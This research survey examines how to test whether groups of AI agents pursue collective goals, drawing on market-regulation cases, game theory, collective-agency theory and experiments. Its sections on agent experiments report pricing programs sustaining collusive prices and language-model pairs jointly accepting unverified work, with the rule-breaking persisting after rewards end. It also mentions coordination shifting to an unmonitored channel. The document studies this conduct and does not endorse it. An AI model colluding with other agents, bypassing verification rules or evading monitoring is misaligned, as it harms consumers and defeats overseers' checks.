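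| | Before the ban | After it began | Before it ended | After it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark pools, suspended shares | 6.00% | 0% | 0% | 4.46% |
| Periodic auctions, suspended shares | 0.53% | 2.05% | 3.38% | 1.56% |
| Dark pools, other shares | 4.40% | 3.85% | 2.68% | 3.05% |
| Periodic auctions, other shares | 0.28% | 0.60% | 1.42% | 1.39% |

After adjusting for changes in the other shares, the ban cut dark trading by 5.43 percentage points and raised periodic auctions by 1.19, so auctions replaced about a fifth of the lost trading at first. *Quasi-Dark Trading* (Johann, Putnins and colleagues, 2019) studied a wider set of European shares. Periodic auctions gained about 1.3 per cent of the market, dealers who trade with their own customers 0.8 per cent, and venues for very large trades 0.6 per cent. Fully transparent markets, which the rule was meant to help, gained only about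 1 per cent.

The ban wasn't the only cause. An early FCA analysis found that periodic auction volume had grown 3.4 times in capped shares and 3.2 times in uncapped ones. But both started from very low levels, and the gap was clearer by the summer. According to the *Call for Evidence on Periodic Auctions* (2019) by ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, auctions reached 4.35 per cent of trading in suspended shares in July 2018, but never exceeded 1.2 per cent in shares that were never under suspension. Only about a quarter of the 33 firms and associations that responded to ESMA named avoidance of the caps as the main reason for the growth. Many cited the prices available in the auctions or protection from high-speed traders.

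Neumeier and colleagues could also identify individual investors, so the member-level benchmark can be applied. They measured the cost of a large order by how far the average price moved against the investor after trading began. During the ban, an investor who sent 10 percentage points more of an order to periodic auctions paid about 0.0117 per cent less, or £117 on an order of £1 million. Before and after the ban, dark pools offered a similar saving of £97. These are associations, but they come from comparing orders in the same share on the same day, and they allow for differences between investors and brokers. So each investor had its own reason to use the auctions. Investors who had relied heavily on dark pools saw no significant change in their costs compared with other investors.

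Neumeier and colleagues report that trading firms including Virtu and Citadel set up systems for trading directly with customers in anticipation of the ban. Each firm stood to win customers for itself, so their foresight isn't evidence of a collective goal.

Separate traders did much worse when they needed to move together. In *Competing for dark trades*, Irvine and Karmaziene examined 141 cases in which only the leading dark pool for a share had to stop trading it. Other pools were available for every share, yet dark trading in the share fell by more than half over the six months. They think the most likely explanation is that orders scattered among several small pools rarely find a match. Where only two pools had been active, traders knew where to go, and 7 per cent of the lost trading moved to the second pool. A group determined to keep trading in the dark could have chosen one pool and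 moved there together. This problem was smaller for the periodic auctions in Britain, where a single operator, CBOE, handled about 90 per cent of the volume.

Mondo Visione's *ESMA* (2025) reports that in October 2025 the EU replaced the two caps with a single 7 per cent cap and three-month suspensions. A speaker quoted in The TRADE's *More instruments than expected could potentially be affected by new SVC* again noticed a shift from dark trading into periodic auctions. But these auctions were already growing between 2022 and 2025, according to A&O Shearman's *ESMA call for evidence on the market structure of European equity markets* (2026), so the new cap may explain only part of the shift.

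### Why a costly move can still be selfish

The investors gained by switching, whereas a firm that destroys stock loses revenue in that round. But a firm may still destroy stock out of self-interest if it expects that selling everything would make the other firm permanently stop destroying stock. When each firm destroys five units, a firm that switches to selling everything gains 100 in that round but loses 50 in every later one.

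Let δ (delta) be the weight that a firm gives to revenue in the next round compared with revenue now. Revenue two rounds ahead then has a weight of δ², and so on. The later losses add up to 50 × (δ + δ² + δ³ + …), which equals 50 × δ/(1 − δ). The firm does better to keep destroying stock if

50 × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 100

This holds when δ is at least 2/3. δ reflects both the firm's patience and the chance that there will be another round. For example, a perfectly patient firm that expects a 10 per cent chance of the market closing after each round has a δ of 0.9, so it would keep destroying stock for its own benefit.

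The same calculation works for other amounts.

| Units each firm destroys | Price | Each firm's revenue | Revenue from selling everything once | Lowest δ that sustains it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 | 1,218 | 1,230 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 46 | 1,242 | 1,290 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 50 | 1,250 | 1,350 | 0.67 |
| 7.5 | 55 | 1,237.50 | 1,425 | 0.83 |

Patient firms can sustain even the price of 55, although both would earn more at 50. So the price alone can't show that the pair has a collective goal.

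Selling everything in every round is also an equilibrium, however patient the firms are, so the threat of retaliation explains how the destruction can last but not how it began. One firm might start alone. It would lose 75 in the first round and, if the other firm followed, gain 50 in each later round. Those gains make up for the loss if its δ is at least 0.6, so a firm that makes a sacrifice to start the arrangement may still be acting only in its own interest.

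### Removing the threat of retaliation

If the firms destroy stock because they fear retaliation, they should stop once retaliation is impossible. The tester can make it impossible by hiding each firm's sales from the other. This requires hiding the price and revenue as well as the destruction until the experiment is over, because a firm that sold 25 units and sees a price of 45 can work out that the other sold 30. Only delaying this information may not be enough, because if a firm could sell everything for two rounds before the other found out, the lowest δ that sustains the destruction would rise only from 0.67 to 0.82.

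The tester can also announce a last round. Nobody can retaliate after it, so a firm that cares only about its own revenue sells everything in that round. If both firms foresee this, the arrangement can collapse as soon as the last round is announced, as the learners' price of $3 could. Real agents may not think that far ahead, so the tester should pay most attention to the last round.

The tester can also make further rounds less likely. If the chance that the market closes after each round rises from 10 to 50 per cent, a patient firm's δ falls from 0.9 to 0.5. Firms that destroy equal amounts can then sustain the destruction of at most 2.5 units each.

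The table compares two patient firms that each try to maximize their own revenue with two that try to maximize their joint revenue. Both pairs start at 50.

| Change | Each firm wants its own revenue | Both firms want joint revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Sales, prices and revenue hidden | 40 | 50 |
| Last round announced | 40 in the last round, perhaps sooner | 50 |
| Chance of closing raised to 50 per cent | 45 at most | 50 |

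A fall to 40 would show that the firms needed the threat of retaliation, but it wouldn't rule out an agreement, since members of a cartel may plan together and still cheat when nobody can catch them.

### Common control, shared values and copies

If the firms go on destroying stock in a hidden last round, fear of retaliation can't be the reason. Several other explanations remain.

One company might control both programs and tell each how much to destroy. To check, the tester could cut the programs off from the company and then raise demand, so that the price becomes 110 minus the number sold. The highest joint revenue would then come from selling 55 units, so each firm should destroy only 2.5. Programs that only follow their last instructions would still destroy five each. If the two programs do this, the goal may belong to the company, and whether the group has it depends on whether the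 tester counts the company as a member.

Alternatively, each program might aim to increase joint revenue, perhaps because one developer trained both. Each then has a reason to destroy a unit even if the other destroys none, because this raises joint revenue from 2,400 to 2,419. The member-level benchmark also predicts the destruction in this case, provided the tester enters each program's actual goal rather than the one its owner gave it. The question of whether the group or its members made the counter-move has no single answer here, because they have the same goal.

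If the two programs are copies of the same model, each may predict that the other will reason exactly as it does, so either both will destroy five units or neither will. A copy that predicts this compares revenue of 1,250 if both do with 1,200 if neither does. It then destroys five, even in a hidden last round and even if it is maximizing only its own revenue. To check for this, the tester could replace one copy with a different model and tell the remaining copy. A program that was relying on the similarity would then sell everything, while one that was maximizing joint revenue would continue to destroy stock.

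### Treating the group as one agent

In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) count a group as a collective agent when a simpler model, with one rational agent in place of the group, correctly predicts how the group responds to interventions.

To check this, a tester needs a detailed model of the members, a simple model of the group, and a translation between them. In the two-firm market, sales of 25 and 25 in the detailed model become sales of 50 by a single seller. The translation also covers interventions, so a fall in demand for both firms becomes a fall in demand for the single seller. The simple model is valid if it gives the same result as the detailed model for every intervention the translation covers.

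Suppose demand falls, so that the price is 90 minus the number sold. A single seller who wants the highest revenue would sell 45 units at a price of 45. A pair seeking joint revenue does the same, so the simple model predicts its behavior correctly. Two separate firms with no fear of retaliation still sell all 60 units, at a price of 30, which the model does not predict.

Jørgensen and colleagues use this method to explain why the actor-critic program can legitimately count as one agent. Kenton and colleagues had found either two agents or one in it. The actor's goal is a high prediction and the critic's goal is an accurate one, so neither has the reward itself as its goal.

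Suppose one action leads to a good state with probability 0.2 and another with probability 0.8. The reward follows with probability 0.9 in the good state and 0.1 in the bad state. An accurate critic predicts 0.26 for the first action and 0.74 for the second, so the actor takes the second. A single agent seeking the reward would make the same choice. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the actor-critic and single-agent descriptions agree for any such probabilities, so the program as a whole acts to maximise reward. But the single-agent description leaves out the critic, so it can't be used to predict what happens if someone tampers with the critic's predictions.

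Shared values don't always make a group act as one agent. In another of the paper's examples, two agents each choose 0 or 1 and receive the same payoff: 2 if both choose 1, 1 if both choose 0, and nothing if they differ. A single agent making both choices would always pick 1 for both, but two separate agents may stay at 0 because either would lose by switching alone. Traders who would all have been better off in another dark pool may have had the same problem. If each agent assumes that the other will adapt to its choice, both choose 1 and they count as a collective agent. So whether a group qualifies can depend on how its members reason about one another as well as on what they want.

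### When the members can't adapt

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that a group can't be a non-trivial agent, one whose policy changes in at least some circumstances, if its members have *independent mechanisms*. This means that each member's decision rule stays the same whatever else changes. Two frozen pricing programs meet this condition as long as nobody retrains them. Two firms that each seek their own profit don't meet it, because each changes its decision rule in response to a tax.

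The result also requires the simple model to distinguish every situation that the members can distinguish. Suppose two programs always destroy five units on quiet days and none on busy days. If the tester doesn't record which days are quiet, the programs will seem to adapt when quiet days become more common, even though their rules haven't changed.

Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that such results could help check AI debates, in which AI systems argue against each other so that a judge can find the truth. Debate depends on the debaters not working together.

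### Choosing the group's goal in advance

Any behaviour by a group or a single agent fits a constant utility, meaning a goal that every outcome satisfies equally well. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that such a goal yields no false predictions only because it yields no real predictions, and they exclude it by requiring a non-trivial agent's behaviour to vary.

That requirement isn't strict enough for a test of collective goals. Without the output rule, two independent firms make 60 units in total, or 52 under a tax of 12. Now imagine a single seller who chooses the total output Q to maximise

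(90 − θ) × Q − 0.75 × Q²

where θ is the tax. This seller would also make 60 units without the tax and 52 with it, and would match the two firms at other tax rates too. But joint profit is (90 − θ) × Q − Q², so the imaginary seller wants something that neither firm wants, separately or together. The two firms behave like one agent even though their output is an ordinary Nash equilibrium.

Jørgensen and colleagues allow the members of a collective agent to have different objectives, and mention a market of buyers and sellers as a possible example. Their definition suits someone who wants a simple way to predict a group, but a tester who wants to know whether the group is pursuing a high price should specify the single agent's goal before the rule changes. If that goal is joint profit, the one-seller model predicts 39 units under the tax, and an actual output of 52 is strong evidence against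 that model.

### A simulation with voters

Jørgensen and colleagues tried their method on a simulated world of 1,000 citizens in five countries. Each citizen benefits from their own country's pollution, up to a point, and suffers from the world's total pollution. The citizens of each country vote on how much it pollutes.

The experimenters then reduced the benefit that individual citizens got from pollution, as a tax might do, and tried to predict each country's new pollution level. Their simple model treated each country as one agent with a goal of the same form as a citizen's. They trained a neural network on 1,000 interventions to predict how changes in the citizens' preferences affect the countries' goals, and tested it on 500 others. They compared its errors with those from assuming that pollution wouldn't change.

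| Voting method | Error if nothing changes | Error of the one-agent model | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves | 1.254 | 0.062 | −95.0% |
| Median | 1.248 | 0.142 | −88.6% |
| Random dictator | 4.645 | 5.077 | +9.3% |

Under Vickrey–Clarke–Groves voting, payments give citizens a reason to report their preferences truthfully, and the country is designed to choose the level that maximises its citizens' total benefit. The small remaining error comes from the learning process. Median voting chooses the middle vote and doesn't explicitly maximise a national goal, but the one-agent model still predicts the results well.

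Under random dictatorship, one citizen drawn by lot decides for each country. The preferences that matter change with every draw, and the model can't predict who will be chosen. The model's poor result shows that a translation for this method was hard to learn, but it doesn't show that none exists.

The simulation compares the one-agent model only with a forecast of no change. Comparing it with a model of separate citizens would have been unfair, because such a model generated the data. With real AI agents, nobody knows the true model in advance, so a tester can compare the two kinds. One model would treat the group as a single agent with the goal named beforehand, and the other would give each member its own goal and allow for retaliation. The tester would fit both to the responses to some of the rule changes and see which predicts the responses to the rest more accurately. At least one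 of the remaining changes should hide the members' actions from one another, since the two models may otherwise make the same predictions.

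## Running the test on groups of AI agents

Most experiments on groups of AI agents disturb a settled group and watch it recover. Far fewer change the rules a settled group works under. In the most complete of these, the result was neither relocation nor a counter-move.

### Forcing one program to cut its price

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020) reports the best-known experiment of this kind. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues had pairs of Q-learning programs set prices against each other. Each program chose from 15 prices and remembered only the prices both had charged in the previous period. Most pairs settled between the one-shot equilibrium price, about 1.47, and the monopoly price, about 1.93. The experimenters then made one program undercut the other for a single period before letting it choose its own prices again.

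In a pair that had settled at 1.78, the other program lowered its price by about 13 per cent, to roughly 1.54, in the period after the cut, regardless of the cut's size. The program that had made the cut set its price just above that. Both prices then climbed, and in most cases the episode ended within five to seven periods. The cut was unprofitable in more than 95 per cent of cases and reduced the program's discounted profit by 3 to 4 per cent on average.

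Calvano and colleagues interpreted this as punishment because, after a small price cut, both programs lowered their prices further before raising them again. They thought a stable system drifting back to its resting point would be unlikely to do this.

Later work has made that reading less certain by showing that prices can dip and recover without a punishment rule. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs and reproduced the dip and recovery. But in 914 of the pairs, all 225 combinations of last period's prices eventually led to the same long-run prices, so prices would return after any push. When the experimenters made one program raise its price to the monopoly level, the other usually cut its own, just as it did when undercut. Even programs filled with random numbers returned to their earlier prices in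 70 per cent of trials, though they took almost three times as long.

They also calculated the most profitable response to each partner's fixed behaviour. It would have earned the average program 17.5 per cent more, so almost none of these pairs were at a Nash equilibrium. The programs kept their strategies because they had stopped experimenting and never tried anything better. Calvano and colleagues had found that about half of their sessions ended at a Nash equilibrium, but Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think their check missed plans that keep deviating for many periods. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, used algorithms that can converge within 50,000 periods and found that learned punishments made a one-period price cut unprofitable in 36 per cent of simulations.

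This dispute is about whether retaliation keeps the price high. Either way, the return to 1.78 is a restoring response, and it would occur whether or not the pair was pursuing that price.

### New partners

Prices that withstand a disturbance may still fall when the programs change partners. Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, trained many pairs of Q-learning programs, stopped the learning, and then matched programs from different pairs. In the same market, the new pairs' prices fell on average to the one-shot equilibrium and stayed there. Each program had adapted its behaviour to the partner it trained with. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso did this with 2,000 new pairings, the excess over the equilibrium price shrank by 80 per cent. It shrank just as much when both programs had charged the same price with their old partners.

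High prices can return if the programs keep learning. In the rematches that Calvano and colleagues ran, the pairs' extra profit fell from 85 per cent to about 20 per cent of what a monopoly would add, then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original training time. Each program was only adjusting its price to earn the most it could, so the members' own goals explain the recovery, though it looks a little like a counter-move.

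Eschenbaum and colleagues also made high prices last by training programs that could remember their own last price but not their rival's. In the markets where these programs learned to charge high prices, they kept charging them when paired with new rivals. Such programs can't detect a rival's price cut, so retaliation can't be what keeps their prices up.

### Language models in copied markets

*Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) applied the forced cut to language models. The researchers copied a running market, made one agent cut its price in the copy, and compared the two versions. This works best if the versions would stay the same without the cut. Models the researchers ran themselves gave matching answers in 94 to 98 per cent of calls, but models reached through OpenAI's service matched in only 23 to 45 per cent. A tester using such a service needs more runs to separate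 the effect of a cut from ordinary variation.

Among nine pricing agents that had instructions but no special training, only GPT-5.2 retaliated against price cuts. A firm maximising its current profit would respond to a 10 per cent cut with one a little over a third as large, whereas GPT-5.2 matched the full cut, but it reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions. The other agents sometimes wrote about price wars but never started one, which is another reason to judge a group by its behaviour under intervention instead of by its messages.

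Tran and Yu also made a neutral rule change by multiplying every cost and price in the market by ten. Like a change of currency, this multiplies the equilibrium price by ten but leaves the market unchanged in real terms. One small model, trained by playing against itself, had learned to charge its unit cost plus 0.50. With a cost of 1, it charged 1.50, close to the equilibrium of 1.47. With a cost of 10, it charged 10.50, when the equilibrium was about 14.70.

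The outcome should have stayed the same relative to the equilibrium, but it moved, and neither an equilibrium nor the pursuit of profit can explain the change. The model was applying a fixed markup that happened to suit the original currency. This check takes little effort, and a tester could run it before the main rule change to find out whether the agents are responding to their market at all.

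### A rule the agents could not follow

Researchers can also compare groups trained from scratch under different rules. When Calvano and colleagues trained programs that gave much less weight to future profit, the extra profit fell from over 80 per cent of the monopoly gain to 16 per cent. But a newly trained group has no earlier outcome to defend, so it can't make a counter-move. The test needs a group that has already settled before the rule changes, as in Cahyono's experiments on agents that check each other's work.

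The task comes from *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction* (2026) by Shi, Zhang and Yang. In the version Cahyono used, two agents called Alice and Bob each check a short computer program for bugs and record an answer. Each agent sends two messages of up to 200 characters, then accepts or rejects its partner's work. Accepting requires the partner's complete log, but the logs run from 2,000 to 24,000 characters and don't fit in the messages, so an agent that follows the rule must reject.

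The reward favours breaking the rule. An agent earns 10 points if its verdict on its partner's work is correct, and another 10 if its partner's verdict on its own work is correct. If the partner gets nine tasks in ten right, an agent that always accepts earns an average of 9 points per task from its own verdicts, while one that always rejects earns 1. This holds whatever verdict the partner gives, so each agent has its own reason to accept. In these experiments, both agents accepting is called collusion, but no shared goal is needed to explain it while the reward lasts.

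In the original experiments, such joint rule-breaking appeared in 94 per cent of runs across ten models. Sometimes the agents agreed on it openly, and sometimes one of them privately relaxed the rule first.

Cahyono took pairs that had already reached this point, saved 15 histories for each of three models, and resumed those 45 histories under different changes, for 1,325 runs in all. Because every change started from the same histories, differences between the results can't come from how a pair first began to break the rule.

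The table shows how often both agents accepted in the episodes after each change.

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops without notice | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops with notice | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Penalty without explanation | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Penalty with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
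| One agent replaced, reward continues | 33% | 79% | 49% |
| One agent replaced, reward stops | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both memories wiped, reward stops | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Never rewarded | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Stopping the reward made little difference to two of the models, even when the agents knew about it. One Gemini agent wrote, "Now, with no rewards, I'm torn", and then accepted. The instructions still asked the agents to maximise their reward, so they might have kept accepting in case it returned. But when Cahyono also removed that instruction for GPT-6-Luna, the pairs still accepted in 59 per cent of episodes. Pairs that had begun with an open agreement were no quicker to stop than the others.

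The penalty took 10 points from an agent each time it accepted without the complete log. If the partner is right nine times in ten, accepting now earns −1 point on average and rejecting earns 1. This gap of 2 points disappears if the partner is always right, so agents that kept accepting lost very little. The audit message did not increase this loss, but it named the violation and had a much larger effect on GPT-6-Luna. All 15 of its pairs accepted less often than when the reward continued.

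### Persistence without a counter-move

In this test, the outcome is joint acceptance and the rule change is the end of the reward. Pairs that never had a reward, and pairs whose memories Cahyono had wiped, accepted in none of their episodes, so the equilibrium prediction is 0 per cent. The pairs that kept their memories went on accepting summaries exactly as before, so they neither fell to the predicted 0 per cent nor made a counter-move.

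This is hysteresis, and it should be a separate verdict. The reward started the behaviour, and the behaviour outlasted the reward because the agents kept their history. A tester with only two verdicts to choose from would see that the pairs hadn't relocated and might wrongly conclude that they were pursuing joint acceptance.

The prediction of 0 comes from observing where the system settles, not from solving an equation. Once the reward is gone, neither verdict earns anything, so incentives alone don't rule out either one. Fresh agents reject because they are following their instructions. The system can settle in either of two states, depending on its history.

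GPT-6-Luna's retained share after the announced stop is (56 − 0)/(83 − 0) = 0.67. The 83 per cent comes from the same histories with the reward left on. It is a better baseline than the 33 per cent recorded before the save, because that figure includes the episodes in which the pairs were still learning to accept.

The figure of 0.67 describes the 15 pairs together, and few of them individually kept up about two-thirds of their rule-breaking. Two pairs never jointly accepted again, seven jointly accepted in every episode or all but one, and the other six fell in between. The retained share also doesn't show how a group kept up its behaviour. The joint-profit firms under the output rule had a retained share of 0.67 too, but they had started destroying stock to keep their price up, whereas these agents did nothing new.

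Hysteresis also depends on the task. In the small pilot on database searches, the announcement nearly ended joint acceptance, but a stop without notice did not.

### Finding where the history is stored

Wiping both memories ended the behaviour in every history. Cahyono then removed one part at a time, after stopping the reward without notice. The table shows how often both agents still accepted.

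| Removed from both memories | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past messages between the agents | 0% | 100% | 45% |
| Reasons given with each verdict | 26% | 99% | 100% |
| Private reflections | 66% | 100% | 90% |

The models evidently stored the behaviour in different places. GPT-6-Luna kept it up only with the old messages, while DeepSeek kept it up whichever single part was removed. In Gemini, it depended on how the behaviour had begun. Without the old messages, Gemini pairs that had once agreed openly still accepted in 96 per cent of episodes, compared with 22 per cent for other Gemini pairs. The agreement had probably left traces elsewhere, for example in the reasons the agents gave for their verdicts.

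In a further trial with five GPT-6-Luna histories, some agents could remember only their last five episodes. Their joint acceptance fell to 24 per cent over the first five episodes after the reward stopped, and to zero over the next five. With full memories, it stayed at 72 per cent throughout. From the sixth episode after the reward stopped, the agents with short memories could recall only unrewarded episodes. In some runs these still included joint acceptance at first, but the agents didn't keep it going without memories of being rewarded for accepting.

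Cahyono tested whether the agents were simply repeating their earlier verdicts. He went back to a point before each pair's first joint acceptance, when most of the verdicts on record were rejections, and changed the rule to allow a verdict based on a summary. Agents that only repeated themselves would have kept rejecting, but 88 of their first 90 verdicts were acceptances. This check is weakest for DeepSeek, whose agents had made only about two rejections on average by then.

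The control rules out blind repetition, but it may not rule out habit altogether. It gave the agents a new rule, whereas ending the reward left the old rule in place and only removed a reason to break it. Agents might keep a habit until new instructions contradict it.

### What the remaining agent did

Cahyono tested whether the behaviour belonged to the pair or to its members by wiping one agent's memory and leaving its partner's intact. With the reward stopped, the wiped agent never accepted, but its partner still accepted in 73 per cent of its verdicts for GPT-6-Luna, 99 per cent for DeepSeek and 56 per cent for Gemini. The GPT-6-Luna figure was still 73 per cent when agents were told that their partner was new.

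This is the reverse of what happened with the Q-learning programs, whose high prices disappeared when their partners changed. The language-model agents had each come to treat a summary as good enough evidence, and they applied that standard to any partner. The habits or beliefs that outlasted the reward therefore belonged to each agent individually, and an observer saw joint acceptance when both agents had them.

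While the reward continued, the newcomers learned to accept too. GPT-6-Luna pairs with one newcomer reached joint acceptance again within five episodes in 15 of 30 runs, compared with 2 of 15 when both agents were new. For Gemini the figures were 13 of 15 and 4 of 15. DeepSeek pairs always reached joint acceptance within five episodes, even when both agents were new. When the newcomer came from a different model, joint acceptance still returned in 69 of 90 runs. The reward gave each newcomer its own reason to accept, and the partner that already accepted only made the process faster, even though the result can look like a group repairing itself.

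In another trial, GPT-6-Luna agents had a chance to protect each other. After the verdicts, an auditor asked each agent whether its partner had sent the complete log. If the agent answered no, its partner would lose 10 points. An agent would lose nothing by falsely answering yes, and the pair would keep the 10 points, so two agents maximising their joint reward should have lied. None of the 60 answers from colluding agents was a false yes, although the same agents had accepted unverified work in 50 of their 60 verdicts. These answers are what one would expect if each agent had relaxed a rule for its own reasons, but a trained reluctance to lie could also explain them, even if the agents did care about joint reward.

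### Repairing the channel

Making the rule possible to follow was the change that worked on all three models without wiping any memories. Cahyono lifted the limit on message length, told the agents that complete logs could now be sent, and made Bob's work faulty. Alice accepted the faulty work in none of 45 cases with GPT-6-Luna, none of 45 with DeepSeek and 2 of 45 with Gemini. Agents with wiped memories accepted none. The change took effect at once, and nobody had to catch an agent breaking the rule first.

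After the repair, Alice could still have ignored the log and approved Bob's work as before, and a pair pursuing joint acceptance would have had good reason to do so. But the reward had always been for correct verdicts, so rejecting faulty work also suits an agent that still wants the reward. The result is evidence against a shared goal of approving each other's work, but not against every goal the agents might have had.

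It also shows that an outcome can be very stable under one change but shift immediately under another. If Cahyono had tested only the reward and the penalty, the behaviour of DeepSeek and Gemini would have seemed almost impossible to alter.

### Hysteresis without memory

A group can carry its history even when no member remembers anything. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, repeatedly showed a language-model agent the current opinions of all the others and asked it to choose between two positions. The agents kept no record of earlier rounds. For nearly all of the models and topics, one formula fitted the chance P that an agent would choose the first position:

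P = ½ × [1 + tanh(β × (m + h))]

Here m is the share of agents holding the first position minus the share holding the second. β measures how strongly agents follow the majority, and h measures how much they favour the first position regardless of the majority. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1.

Suppose β is 2 and h is 0.05. When opinion is evenly divided, an agent chooses the first position 55 per cent of the time, so the group drifts towards it. But if 95 per cent of the group already holds the second position, m is −0.9 and an agent chooses the first only 3 per cent of the time. The group then stays with the second position, even though its members slightly prefer the first. If h were 0.5, an agent facing the same majority would choose the first position 17 per cent of the time, which is enough for the group to gradually return to it.

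In one experiment, the researchers added 35 agents with fixed opinions to a group of 50 agents running Google's Gemma 3 27B, and later removed them. On a question about gender and biological sex, the group changed sides and did not change back even after the removal. On a question about renewable energy and fossil fuels, adding 225 such agents shifted the group's opinion only while they were present.

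If the group keeps its new opinion, a push in the opposite direction would help to show whether it is defending that opinion. De Marzo and colleagues slowly increased the pressure in one direction and then in the other. On the question about gender, the group switched sides in both directions, each time later than it would have without its history. It kept whichever opinion the last strong push had favoured, whereas a group pursuing one of the two opinions should have tried to return to it.

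These agents had no memories to wipe. The history was contained in the opinions they could see around them, so the tester would have to reset those opinions instead.

### Why the market pilots failed

In the checking task, fresh agents reject by default, so the tester can compare the established pairs with them. Cahyono's two market pilots had no such default, and their results show how misleading the comparison is without one.

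In the first pilot, three of five markets had settled near the monopoly price. When Cahyono left both firms in place, prices stayed in that range in all 30 periods observed. When one firm was replaced, prices were in that range in 9 of 30 periods, and when both were replaced, in 1 of 30. The new firms had opened above the monopoly price, so customers were no better off, although these figures alone suggest that replacing the firms ended the collusion.

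The second pilot was an auction in which the competitive price was $90. When Cahyono saved the five sessions, only one was trading above $92, at $97.13. In every session, the price then stayed the same for ten hours, whatever the change. It stayed the same even when the sellers lost their memories, because they copied the last price from the public record. A retained share would be meaningless here, because fresh agents gave no separate equilibrium price to measure it against. To fix this, a tester could hide the earlier trades and give each seller several lots, so that a lower price would win more sales.

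### The missing counter-move

A group of AI agents would give the clearest evidence of a collective goal if it lost its usual means of producing an outcome and then restored that outcome in a new way that no member would have chosen for its own benefit. A search found no experiment with this result. The nearest case is in *Monitoring One Channel Is Not Communication Control* (2026), where a simple trained system moved its coordination to a second channel when using the first was penalized, but the designers had built in both channels. Jørgensen and colleagues mention language-model agents as a possible use for their theory of collective agency, but their examples are the actor-critic program and the simulated voters.

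This is weak evidence that such groups don't pursue goals, because most experiments left the old means available and so didn't give the groups an opportunity to show otherwise. Stopping the reward didn't prevent anyone from accepting a summary. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) gave language-model firms a written ban on collusion, but it had no reliable effect, so the firms didn't need to find another method.

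One of Cahyono's smaller trials did remove the old means of colluding. It kept the reward but cut off all communication between GPT-6-Luna agents, so they had no summaries to rely on. They could still have accepted each other's work unseen, which would usually have been rewarded. Agents that had been colluding accepted work unseen in only 4 of 60 verdicts, and fresh agents in 1 of 60. This result is close to relocation. But accepting work unseen is a crude alternative that leaves an agent with no evidence to cite, so the trial can't show what the agents would have done with a better one.

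The two-firm market under the output rule would be a better test. A tester could let language-model firms settle at a price of 55, save their histories, and then require each firm to make 30 units while allowing it to destroy stock. Before interpreting the result, the tester would have to confirm that new firms under the same rule sell nearly everything, at a price close to 40. If the established firms began destroying stock, the tester could restart them from the same saved histories with sales, prices and revenue hidden, and check whether they still destroyed stock when neither could detect the other selling more.

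## What a regulator can shift when the outcome is an equilibrium

If an outcome is an equilibrium, a regulator can move it by changing the incentives behind it, and can usually calculate at least which way it will move. Correcting the outcome once has no lasting effect. If a regulator wants a price below 40 in the two-firm market and orders one firm to make 40 units for a single round, the price drops to 30 but then swings back to 40, as it did after the forced cut in output. If it instead pays a subsidy of 9 per unit, each firm makes 33 units and the price settles at 34. When the subsidy ends, the price returns to 40.

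The subsidy costs 594 a round, and the regulator has to keep paying it because 34 is not an equilibrium price without it. When a market has several equilibria, the regulator can instead move the firms from one to another, which is cheaper.

### Steering learners between equilibria

Suppose two shops each choose whether to label their prices per bottle or per litre. Customers find prices per litre easier to compare, so each shop earns 1 a round if both label per bottle and 0.5 if both label per litre. If the labels differ, confused customers go elsewhere and both shops earn nothing. Both labelling per bottle and both labelling per litre are Nash equilibria, because a shop that switches alone earns nothing. The regulator prefers the per-litre equilibrium.

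*Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2023) shows how a mediator, such as this regulator, can lead the shops to label per litre if they are no-regret learners. A player's *regret* is the most it could have earned by taking one fixed action in every round, given what the others did, minus what it did earn. If a shop earned 60 over 100 rounds but would have earned 75 by always labelling per litre, its regret is at least 15. A *no-regret learner*'s regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so its average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

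Each round, the regulator pays any shop that labels per litre a small bonus α (alpha), plus 1 if the other shop labels per bottle. The table shows what one shop earns.

| | Other shop uses bottles | Other shop uses litres |
|---|---|---|
| **Bottles** | 1 | 0 |
| **Litres, without payments** | 0 | 0.5 |
| **Litres, with payments** | 1 + α | 0.5 + α |

With the payments, a shop earns at least α more by using litres than by using bottles, whatever the other shop does. Once both shops use litres, each receives only α.

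A shop gives up at least α whenever it uses bottles. If its regret over T rounds is at most √T, it can use bottles in at most √T/α rounds. With 10,000 rounds and a bonus of α = 0.1, the limit is 1,000 rounds, or 10 per cent. Each shop then receives at most 0.2 a round on average, with 0.1 for the bonus and 0.1 for the rounds in which the other shop uses bottles. With 100 million rounds, the regulator can lower the bonus to 0.01, and the average payment is at most 0.02. In general, the average payment shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/4).

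The total still grows, from at most 2,000 per shop to at most 2 million in these examples, and Zhang and colleagues prove that no fixed total budget can guarantee success. Their proof uses a similar game, in which the players can stay at an equilibrium that the mediator wants them to leave. The mediator can make that equilibrium unattractive in some rounds by offering payments, but the players can collect more than half a unit each time, so a budget of 100 runs out within 200 such rounds. The players can spend nearly all the other rounds at the old equilibrium while their regret grows no faster than √T. Real shops might stay with litres after the payments stopped, since neither would gain by switching back alone, but the no-regret assumption doesn't guarantee this.

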